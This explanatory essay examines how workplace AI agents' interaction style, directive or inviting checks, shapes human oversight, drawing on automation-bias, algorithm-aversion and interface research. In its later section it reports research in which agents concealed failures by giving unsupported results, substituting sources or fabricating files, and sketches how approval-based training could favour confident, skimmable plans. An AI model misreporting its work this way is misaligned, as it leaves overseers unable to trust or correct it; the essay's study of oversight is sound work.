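# How the interaction style of workplace AI agents affects human oversight and the quality of work

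## What an agent's interaction style is, and how checking its work fails

A workplace AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task at work using tools such as files, code or a web browser, with some freedom over how it does so. Unlike a chatbot, which returns one answer to one question, an agent starts from a goal, makes a plan, opens files, runs programs, looks at the results and chooses its next step, often many times over. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines agents by their ability to plan and act. By this definition, a tool that only completes a programmer's line of code is not an agent, while Claude Code is one because it can plan and make changes across a software project. Programmers have adopted agents more than most professions have, but people also use them for data analysis, scientific research and work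 on the web.

Agents make mistakes, so a person usually checks their work. Human oversight means a person's monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping of an AI system's work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that an organisation must deliberately give someone this job, train them and leave them able to intervene. With workplace agents, the overseer is usually the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users are supposed to judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe and correct while also trying to get their own work done with it. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed oversaw agents at four points. They set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it produced.

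An agent's interaction style is the way it presents its work and involves the person. An agent with a directive style gives one firm recommendation or finished result and seldom asks for input. For example, such an agent might reconcile 212 supplier invoices with the purchase orders and delivery records for a company's accounts department. It reports that it has verified all 212 invoices and that the clerk should pay them, but doesn't mention that four did not match or that it settled those by its own judgement.

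In a style that invites checking, an agent states doubts, assumptions or alternatives, asks questions, and points to what a person should verify. For example, an agent matching invoices might report that 208 matched and four did not. It lists the four with the conflicting documents, says that it treated small price differences as rounding, and asks whether to hold the four or pay them.

### Four design choices in one report

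The report that invites checking sounds more modest, but tone is not the only difference. The two reports differ in at least four design choices, and a designer could make each one independently.

One part of interaction style is how the agent words its claims. "Matched, if small differences are rounding" leaves some room for doubt, while "verified" leaves none. Another part is when the agent stops to ask. The directive agent hands over a finished job, while the checking-inviting agent stops before any money moves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews several agents of the second kind, which let a person steer during the task. They did better than fully autonomous versions, although the back-and-forth added steps in one test with simulated users.

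Another choice is the order of judgement, meaning whether the person forms a view before or after seeing the agent's answer. Under either style, the clerk sees the agent's verdict first for 208 invoices. For the remaining four, the checking-inviting agent offers no verdict, so the clerk has to reach one unaided. The last choice is what evidence the agent shows. It might show none, the two documents that disagree, or a complete trace, which records its plan, actions and reasons. But Mitchell and colleagues describe such traces as long, dense and faster to arrive than a person can read.

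Designers can mix these choices freely. An agent could recommend payment in the firmest terms and still attach every relevant document, while an agent that hedges every sentence could attach nothing. The hedging would make the second agent sound humble but wouldn't help the clerk check its work.

Most experiments vary only one of the four. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, for instance, Benk and Miller (2026) gave everyone the same word puzzles and changed the form of the AI's help, chiefly whether it recommended an answer. Varying one element at a time lets researchers tell which change mattered, but a single experiment of this kind, such as one on hedged wording, cannot show the effect of a whole style.

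The checking-inviting report also includes a fact that the directive one omits, which is that four invoices failed to match. A clerk who holds those four after reading the report has not become a more careful checker, because the agent found the problem. The real test of oversight is whether the clerk catches errors among the other 208 invoices, where the agent found nothing wrong and may have been mistaken. The checking-inviting report could even make the clerk less likely to catch them, if a list of four doubtful invoices leads the clerk to assume that the rest are correct.

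### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists studied it long before AI agents existed, mostly in aircraft cockpits. In their research on airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information.

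The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the clerk pays a duplicate invoice because the agent recommended it, even though the ledger shows the earlier payment. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the clerk does not check a supplier's bank details because the agent did not mention that they had changed.

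In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes the classic experiment. Eighty students flew a simplified cockpit on a desktop computer. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while also pressing the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Eight short flights contained 100 such events. Half the students had only the map and gauges, and the other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable but that the other instruments were.

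The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

The students followed the aid although the correct answer was on the same screen. Asked afterwards how often the aid's instructions were right, they guessed about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not explain their behaviour. In an interview with Aviation Today (2000), Skitka gave a simpler explanation, that people like to take short cuts. She and her colleagues also suspected that people make less effort when they share a job, even with a computer, and that they treat the computer as an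 authority.

Professional pilots did little better in one simulated flight that Aviation Today describes. The cockpit's alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots had been told that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

An aid can weaken checking and still improve the overall result if it is right often enough. In the student experiment, participants with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Those with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way as the aid got worse, the gains and losses would cancel once it failed on roughly a fifth of events,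 though that figure is an extrapolation from one laboratory task.

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a further group received the order to check along with an explanation of automation bias and its two kinds of error. Neither a second crew member, the word "Verify" nor the order to check alone made a difference. The explanation reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training.

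A standing reminder to check, attached to every output, had no measurable effect. The reminder was much cruder than an agent that names four particular invoices, because it didn't show which instructions were wrong, but it does resemble the small print under a chat window warning that AI can make mistakes.

The setting limits how far these results generalize. The participants were students earning course credit, and an event disappeared after ten seconds if they did nothing. An accounts clerk has much more time and may have to answer for the payment. But the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, while checking an invoice means opening three documents, so a clerk would be much more tempted to skip it.

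### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Complacency is a related idea that concerns watching more than deciding. A person is complacent when they detect a system's malfunctions less well than they would doing the job by hand, generally because the system has seemed reliable. In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap heavily, because in both cases people direct their attention away from the automated system.

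Complacency can be understandable, since a clerk with a full inbox has good reason to spend less time checking a tool that has been right for months. But the tool's record is little evidence that today's batch is correct, and a clerk who has stopped checking won't notice when the tool starts making mistakes.

Attention can also fail at more than one point. Someone may never open the purchase order. They may open it, see the discrepancy and decide that the agent probably knows better. Or they may look at both figures without noticing that they differ. An agent that displays its evidence mainly helps with the first of these.

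More fundamentally, automation tends to leave people with the kind of work they do worst. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, and researchers on AI oversight still start from it. A designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

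Bainbridge saw two problems with the monitoring, the first of which is attention. Laboratory work on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The other problem is that the operator lacks the knowledge to check the system, however hard they try. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought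 in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the results either.

Taking over from an automated system is no easier than monitoring it. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel when the alarm sounds, and may also have lost the skill to run the process through lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most investment in training.

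Mitchell and colleagues argue that all this applies to AI agents, and much of it does, though more to some tasks than others. The half-hour limit applies to people watching a live display, whereas a clerk reviewing a finished reconciliation can take breaks. The limit is more relevant to a developer who approves an agent's requests one after another, a routine in which attention also declines. The knowledge problem depends on the task. A clerk can check an agent's matching by comparing the invoice with the purchase order, however sophisticated the agent's method was. A manager who receives a forecast from an agent that read 400 reports has no comparable document to check it against.

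One of Bainbridge's recommendations anticipates the style that invites checking. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when a better technical method exists. This sacrifices some of the speed and performance the company bought the machine for.

### Separating good judgement from suspicion

Automation bias leads to overreliance, which means accepting output that is wrong. The opposite mistake, underreliance, means rejecting output that is right. A person can avoid one mistake entirely by always making the other. The clerk who rejects all 212 invoices pays no bad ones but also rejects every good one. A test of whether a reporting style helps people check must therefore measure how well they tell good output from bad separately from how readily they object in general.

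Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar operators, does this with two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. Treat each piece of the agent's output as either faulty or sound, and let the reviewer either flag it or pass it. A hit is flagging a faulty output, and the hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. A false alarm is flagging a sound output, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Then:

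d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is about 0.84, and Z(0.2) is about −0.84.

Every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The theory in this form assumes that they follow two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves and measures how well the reviewer tells faulty output from sound. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the point at which the reviewer starts to flag. It is negative when slight grounds are enough and positive when the reviewer wants strong ones.

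Benk and Miller use the same formulas, but their participants looked for a theme among sixteen words, and a hit meant recognising a theme that was there. A low criterion in their experiment therefore means readiness to accept that a theme is present, whereas here it means readiness to object to the agent's work. Anyone comparing figures between studies first has to check what each study counts as a hit.

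In a hypothetical example, Reviewer A flags 80% of faulty outputs and 30% of sound ones, while Reviewer B flags 70% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones.

For A, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52), and for B, d′ = 0.52 − (−0.84). Both are about 1.37 before rounding the parts. Their criteria differ, at about −0.16 for A and +0.16 for B. A correctly judges 80% of faulty outputs and 70% of sound ones, while B correctly judges 70% of faulty outputs and 80% of sound ones. When half of all outputs are faulty, both are therefore 75% accurate. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would not see that A makes more false alarms and B lets more faults through.

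People would be unlikely to keep using an agent if half its outputs were faulty. Suppose instead that it produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are faulty.

| | Faulty outputs caught | Faulty outputs missed | Sound outputs flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80 | 20 | 270 | 710 |
| Reviewer B | 70 | 30 | 180 | 790 |
| Nobody checks | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

Reviewer A catches ten more faults than B but raises ninety more false alarms. Fewer than one in four of A's flags point to a real fault. Accuracy has also become a poor guide, because passing everything unread gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, more often than either reviewer does.

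The better reviewer for a company depends on what the mistakes cost, which the formulas don't include. If each needless flag takes ten minutes to clear up, A's extra ninety take fifteen hours. That time is worth it to stop ten duplicate payments of £30,000, but not ten of £30.

If an agent's hedged wording only makes reviewers warier of everything it produces, reviewers like B will become like A, catching more faulty outputs but raising many more false alarms, with the same d′. For a reviewer to flag 80% of faulty outputs and only 20% of sound ones, d′ has to rise to about 1.68. That requires something that helps the reviewer tell bad outputs from good ones, such as the right document to look at, or doubts that the agent expresses mostly about work that is wrong.

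### Three outcomes that need separate measures

Employers want to know more than how often people catch errors and raise false alarms. Researchers on AI assistance measure whether people follow the advice, whether they catch its errors, and whether the finished work is better. Any one of these can easily change without the others changing.

Seven of the 212 invoices in the earlier example could be wrong: the four that failed to match and three duplicates that the agent mistook for sound. In that case, with the directive report, the clerk pays all 212. With the checking-inviting report, the clerk holds the four and pays the other 208. The clerk follows the agent's lead completely in both cases and misses all three duplicates. The checking-inviting report therefore leads to four fewer errors, but the clerk's own checking has not improved.

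A distrustful clerk might instead redo the whole reconciliation from the original documents and find all seven, but this would take the working day that the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites a similar problem in a 1980 experiment, where operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Skitka's students show the opposite combination. They followed most of the wrong instructions (errors of commission) and missed far more of the unannounced events (errors of omission) than students without the aid, but they still got more right overall. Someone who counted only these errors would want to remove the aid and would overlook the better total. But the total hides the errors, so it is the wrong measure for a task in which the rare failures do the most harm.

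Official definitions of oversight mostly concern the finished result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing harm or making decisions better and fairer. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list three ways to do this, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it selectively enough that person and AI together outperform either alone.

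Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and proxy measures, and agreement with the AI is among the easiest of these to record. Researchers can therefore show that people agreed with an AI less often without knowing whether they stopped more errors, such as incorrect invoices.

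## The case for agents that recommend firmly and rarely interrupt

Many developers of coding agents and other workplace tools want an agent that finishes the job, reports the result plainly and seldom stops to ask. They still expect people to check the work, but they think human attention is scarce and frequent questions waste it. Some psychologists who study advice support them for a different reason, having found that people often reject a computer's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

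### The cost of interrupting

The most immediate complaint about agents that interrupt is lost time. When Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says this "created unnecessary friction in the flow of longer tasks". A developer might hand over a forty-minute job, go to a meeting, and return to find that the agent stopped after three minutes to ask which of two folders to use. Answering takes seconds, but the question has delayed the job by most of an hour.

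Interface designers have long treated this as a trade-off. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares a task with its user, where either can take the next step. Several are about restraint. Software should add real value over doing the job by hand, time its offers around the user's attention, and consider the harm of bothering someone needlessly before it asks a question. When it is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly. Other principles let the user easily dismiss the software or refine what it produced, so that wrong guesses do little harm. Professor Mutlu still presents the paper as the foundational framework for software that acts on its own initiative in a 2026 university course on interaction design.

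Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built the principles into LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. LookOut used the text of an email to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar, asked whether the user wanted it opened, or did nothing. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared.

The choice among the three depends on expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Let g be the probability, judged from the email, that the user wants to schedule a meeting. Opening the calendar without asking then has an expected utility of:

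g × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − g) × (value if the user does not)

Both values range from 0 to 1. The software uses formulas of the same form to calculate the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. The values below are hypothetical.

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
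| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when the probability is below about 27%, ask when it is between 27% and 78%, and open the calendar when it is higher. A needless question does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the value of a needless question falls from 0.7 to 0.5, LookOut should ask only when the probability is between 38% and 71%.

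This framework would produce more questions if the values were different, so it does not inherently favour silence. Horvitz also argued for the rule without measuring its benefit, including whether it saved users any time. He did time how long users read a message before they opened the calendar, and found that they wanted longer with longer messages.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that has completed a piece of work faces a similar choice. It can go ahead, or it can ask the person to check first. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, r the chance that the person catches an error when asked, L the cost of an uncaught error and q the cost of asking. The expected costs are:

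Going ahead: (1 − p) × L

Asking: q + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L

If the agent asks, the person pays q every time and still suffers the errors they fail to catch. Subtracting one cost from the other shows that asking is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × r × L > q

Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time, an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, and answering a question takes 2 minutes. If the person catches every error, each question saves an average of 0.05 × 1 × 60 = 3 minutes, so it is worth asking. If they catch only half, it saves 1.5 minutes and isn't. Asking breaks even if the person catches two errors in three.

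Horvitz's framework has no equivalent of r, because LookOut's users always knew whether they wanted to schedule a meeting. When an agent asks a clerk to confirm 212 invoice matches, the clerk may have no idea whether the matches are correct. In signal detection theory, r is the clerk's hit rate. The rule implies, uncomfortably, that an agent should ask people to check its work less often when they are worse at checking. A designer could also try to raise r, for instance by showing the clerk better evidence.

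The rule also assumes that nobody checks the work later. If a developer will review all of an agent's code before using it, an early question is useful only if it prevents errors the review would miss or avoids rework.

### Routine questions and blanket hedging

So far the calculation treats each question separately, but one question can affect how people answer the next. Someone who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row is likely to read the thirty-first less carefully. Because of this decline in attention, called approval fatigue, r falls as the number of questions rises.

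Suppose an agent asks 40 questions a day and the tired user catches only 30% of the errors. With the other figures unchanged, each question saves an average of 0.9 minutes but takes 2 to answer, for a net loss of 44 minutes a day. Now suppose the agent asks only five questions, about work that has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the user has enough attention left to catch 90% of the errors. Each question then saves an average of 16.2 minutes, for a net saving of 71 minutes a day. Asking fewer questions can therefore improve oversight, provided the agent can identify the work most likely to be wrong.

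The same reasoning applies to hedged wording. If an agent adds "please double-check this" to everything, the warning is as little use as the word "Verify" was to Skitka's students. Suppose instead that 50 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that it expresses doubt about 40 outputs, 25 of which are wrong. More than six in ten of its warnings are then about real errors, so a busy person has good reason to check the outputs it flags. The other 25 errors come with no warning, and their unhedged wording may make them harder to spot.

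This is an argument for expressing doubt selectively. It doesn't support the directive invoice agent, which found four mismatches and settled them without telling anyone. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a 2026 guide for developers, includes a sample prompt that strikes a similar balance by instructing the model to give a clear recommendation when it has enough context, explain important tradeoffs, and "name uncertainty without becoming evasive".

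### When people overrule better advice

Firm recommendations might also improve the quality of the work. If an agent is right much more often than its user, a user who frequently overrules it will usually make the work worse.

People do turn down better advice, and one example is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using application details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's results instead, some saw both, and a control group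 saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though it was the better forecaster in all five experiments. Human forecasts about business students had 15–29% more error than the model's, and human rankings of US states by airline passengers had 90–97% more. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model beat the human. Even these participants chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts, compared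 with $1.38 from their own.

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people react to mistakes. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly kept their confidence in human forecasters who made larger ones. Participants saw actual forecasting errors, and the experiments did not vary how confidently the model presented its forecasts. The results therefore don't show that an agent that states every doubt provokes the same reaction and leads people to throw away good work, as a defender of the directive style could argue. Someone who uses an agent every day will also notice its mistakes before long, however firm its tone.

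Giving people some control over the result may reduce their aversion to algorithms, even if the agent's tone is no firmer. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

Other experiments found that people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them guess again after seeing an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some participants were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured "weight on advice", the share of the distance between the first guess and the advice that a person moved. Someone who went from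 143 pounds to 152 covered 9 of the 20 pounds, a score of 0.45. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. People also moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26).

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues did not show participants how accurate the algorithm had been, and they point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg's team reused the airline task without showing the model's record, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. People seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. Users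 of workplace agents see mistakes regularly, so in that respect they resemble the participants who turned away from the model.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on forecasts about politics and business. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, which suggests that they trusted their own judgement too much and had no particular dislike of machines. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the public, who relied on it more. Many people who use workplace agents are experts in their field, so they may also reject good output.

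The calculation for asking can include this risk. Let F be the person's false alarm rate when asked, and W the cost of each wrong rejection. Asking then pays only when:

(1 − p) × r × L > q + p × F × W

With the earlier figures, suppose the person wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and each wrong rejection wastes 30 minutes. The right-hand side is then about 3.4 minutes. The question would not be worthwhile even if the person caught every error, because that would save only 3 minutes.

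These experiments show that people underuse advice that is better than their own judgement. They do not show that a firmer tone would help, and deferring more leads to mistakes when the advice is bad, as it did for Skitka's students.

### What developers tell agents to do

In its 2025 prompting guide, OpenAI gives developers an instruction for making GPT-5 work more independently: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent should instead make the most reasonable assumption, continue, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards. The *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* includes the same prompt as a remedy for behaviour OpenAI calls "overly deferential".

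In its prompt, Cursor instructs its agent almost never to ask whether to proceed with a plan. The agent makes the changes, and the user accepts or rejects them. In other guidance, OpenAI advises developers to have the model ask for approval only after it has prepared a concrete result to review. A person can often judge a finished change more easily than a description of one, which raises r. But reading the change takes longer than answering a question about a plan, and if the plan was wrong, all the work built on it is wasted. This approach makes sense when running the agent costs little and the result is short enough to read properly.

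More recent guidance sets conditions for asking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* suggests telling the model to ask only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk, and to keep the question narrow. OpenAI also advises against words like "always" and "never" for matters of judgement, including when to ask for clarification. It still prefers models to proceed with the task. Its guidance for the GPT-6.2 models notes that the Astra version may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and recommends letting it make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks.

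An agent can interrupt rarely and still keep its work visible. The GPT-5 guide also recommends that agents announce a plan at the start and report progress as they go, so that users can follow along without answering anything. It makes exceptions for risky tools, saying that an agent should ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search. In the calculation, L is far larger for a payment than for a search.

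The advice comes from companies that sell these agents, and it draws on their experience building and tuning them. It is good evidence of what developers find annoying, but much weaker evidence of how many errors users miss when an agent stops asking.

### Where the argument fails

The argument for asking few questions depends on the agent estimating p well. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 99% chance of being right, but the true figure is 90%. With L at 60 minutes and a person who catches every error, the agent would calculate that a question saves 0.6 minutes and would not ask. The question would really have saved 6 minutes, three times as long as it takes. An overconfident agent therefore stays silent when a question would help most. The estimate also has to be accurate for each type of task, because an agent that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time on routine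 invoices and 60% on unusual ones.

LookOut's task was easier than some agents' because its predictions could be checked quickly. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from whether users opened their calendars soon after reading a message. Coding agents can get comparable feedback by running tests, which OpenAI recommends in its GPT-5.5 guidance. But an agent that writes a market forecast may not get such feedback for a year.

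Irreversible actions cause a different problem. The GPT-5 prompt's reason for proceeding on an assumption is that "you can always adjust later", and Cursor's agent can be bold because the user can reject its edits. Neither reason applies to an agent that has wired money to a fraudster or deleted the only copy of a file. A large L covers some of these cases, but then the decision to ask depends on tiny differences in p. Suppose an uncaught error loses 100 hours (6,000 minutes) and the person catches half of all errors. A two-minute question saves an average of 3 minutes if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, but only 0.3 minutes if it is right 99.99% of the time, which is too little to justify asking. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of similar past cases, which few organisations have, so asking before any irreversible step is safer than relying on the estimate.

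OpenAI's own testing gives some support to confirmation steps. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported that, in an evaluation, the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation and automated review further improved both models' results. OpenAI reports the two safeguards together, so the result does not show how much confirmation contributed by itself.

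The argument is also weak where the right choice depends on what the user values. Whether to treat a small price difference as rounding, or to delay a payment at the risk of upsetting a supplier, is a matter of company policy, so greater accuracy doesn't help the agent decide. A short question is often worthwhile here, because the person is much more likely to give a useful answer than when asked to find a hidden error (r is close to 1). OpenAI's 2026 advice allows for such a question if the agent recognises that the answer would change the result. If the agent doesn't recognise this, it will apply its own assumption to all 212 invoices, and the clerk may learn of the rounding rule only from a note at the end, after the money has gone out.

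## The case for agents that invite people to check and challenge them

People who want agents to invite checking argue that a person can oversee only what an agent makes visible, and can correct it only while there is still time to dispute it. If a clerk learns which rounding rule an agent used only after the money has gone out, it is too late to object. To catch and correct an error, the clerk needs a reason to check, something to check, and a way to change what happens next. A smooth, confident report removes the reason to check, even for a diligent clerk with plenty of time.

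People can't always check an agent's decisions by inspecting the finished work. They often can with code, which a developer can read line by line. But a list of 212 paid invoices doesn't show that the agent treated some price differences as rounding, and many of an agent's other decisions aren't visible in the result either. The agent's own account may not supply the missing information. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles concealed the failure by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. They also cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Polish can therefore do harm by reassuring people about work that nobody has checked.

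### Designing for the agent or for the overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argue that developers design agents around the agent's own processing. Developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. An agent therefore shows whatever it happens to generate, such as its reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan. But a clerk about to approve a payment needs to know what will change, whether anyone can undo it, and what the agent assumed. Vendors tell users to "double-check" the output but give them almost no means of doing so.

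The clerk has to do this checking while also trying to get the invoices paid by Friday. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at each approval the user has to judge the step as an expert would, remember where it fits in a long plan and anticipate its side effects.

Poor oversight may also make later agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired clerk might approve a plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have refused it for not explaining how the agent will find duplicates. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, leaving the next clerk with even less to question.

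A hypothetical case shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Two versions of an agent each produce 100 plans, of which 10 are faulty. The first version writes confident plans, and users approve all 90 sound ones and 8 of the faulty ones. The second lists its assumptions, and users approve 86 sound plans and 3 faulty ones. A developer who compares approval rates will see 98% for the first version and 89% for the second, and will keep the first, although its users approved more than twice as many faulty plans.

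Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any working agent. The danger also depends on what the developer rewards. A coding agent trained on whether its programs pass good tests should be less exposed to it than one trained on whether users click "approve".

### Help from developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues collect ways to keep overseers alert and skilled, taken from research on automation, psychology and interface design, and add a few of their own. Some are for agent developers and others for the organisations that deploy agents.

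Several of the developers' measures add friction on purpose. Steps like these, which make a person think before seeing or accepting an AI's answer, are known as cognitive forcing. The clerk might have to record a verdict on the ten largest invoices before seeing the agent's, which prevents anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen. The interface could also let the clerk choose whether to see the agent's answer. Before a large payment, it could display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also block the bank transfer until someone has verified the account number.

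Other measures save the clerk's attention for the decisions that need it. The developer could let the agent settle exact matches below £500 without asking but never let it change a supplier's bank details. The agent could finish all the invoices from one supplier and present them together so the clerk can compare them. Ordinary software could check arithmetic and account numbers beforehand, leaving the clerk only the questions that require judgement.

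Developers and employers can also monitor the oversight itself. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, the reviewer may have stopped reading. They can test this more directly by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. An accounts department could slip 20 fake duplicates into the agent's output over a few months and remove them before any payment. If the clerk caught 12, then r, the chance that a person catches an error when asked, would be roughly 60%. In the earlier example, a question was worth asking only if r was at least two in three, so the agent would need to give this clerk better evidence or ask fewer questions.

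Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them may also leave a page open for longer without reading it.

Employers can also teach reviewers which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. They can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have clerks reconcile some invoices without the agent so that they keep the skill. Reviewers should know the work and should not benefit from approving it, so a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared each day is a poor choice.

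Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these measures together because they fail in different ways. A searching question is useless if the clerk is too tired to think about it, but if the clerk misses a planted error, the lapse can still be detected. However, their paper argues a position and does not test how well the measures work together.

### Software that argues with its user

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft in Cambridge, makes a bolder proposal to turn "robot secretaries into Socratic gadflies". The published article opens with a history professor who asks an AI how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The AI replies with the general consensus that Jefferson championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. This is of little use to the professor because her course disputes the habit of telling American history through great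 white men.

Sarkar blames a narrow idea of what AI could be. In a preprint of the article, he writes that people imagine either a compliant servant or a rebellious threat. He proposes a "provocateur" in between, which would ask probing questions, challenge assumptions, offer other viewpoints and criticise the user's approach.

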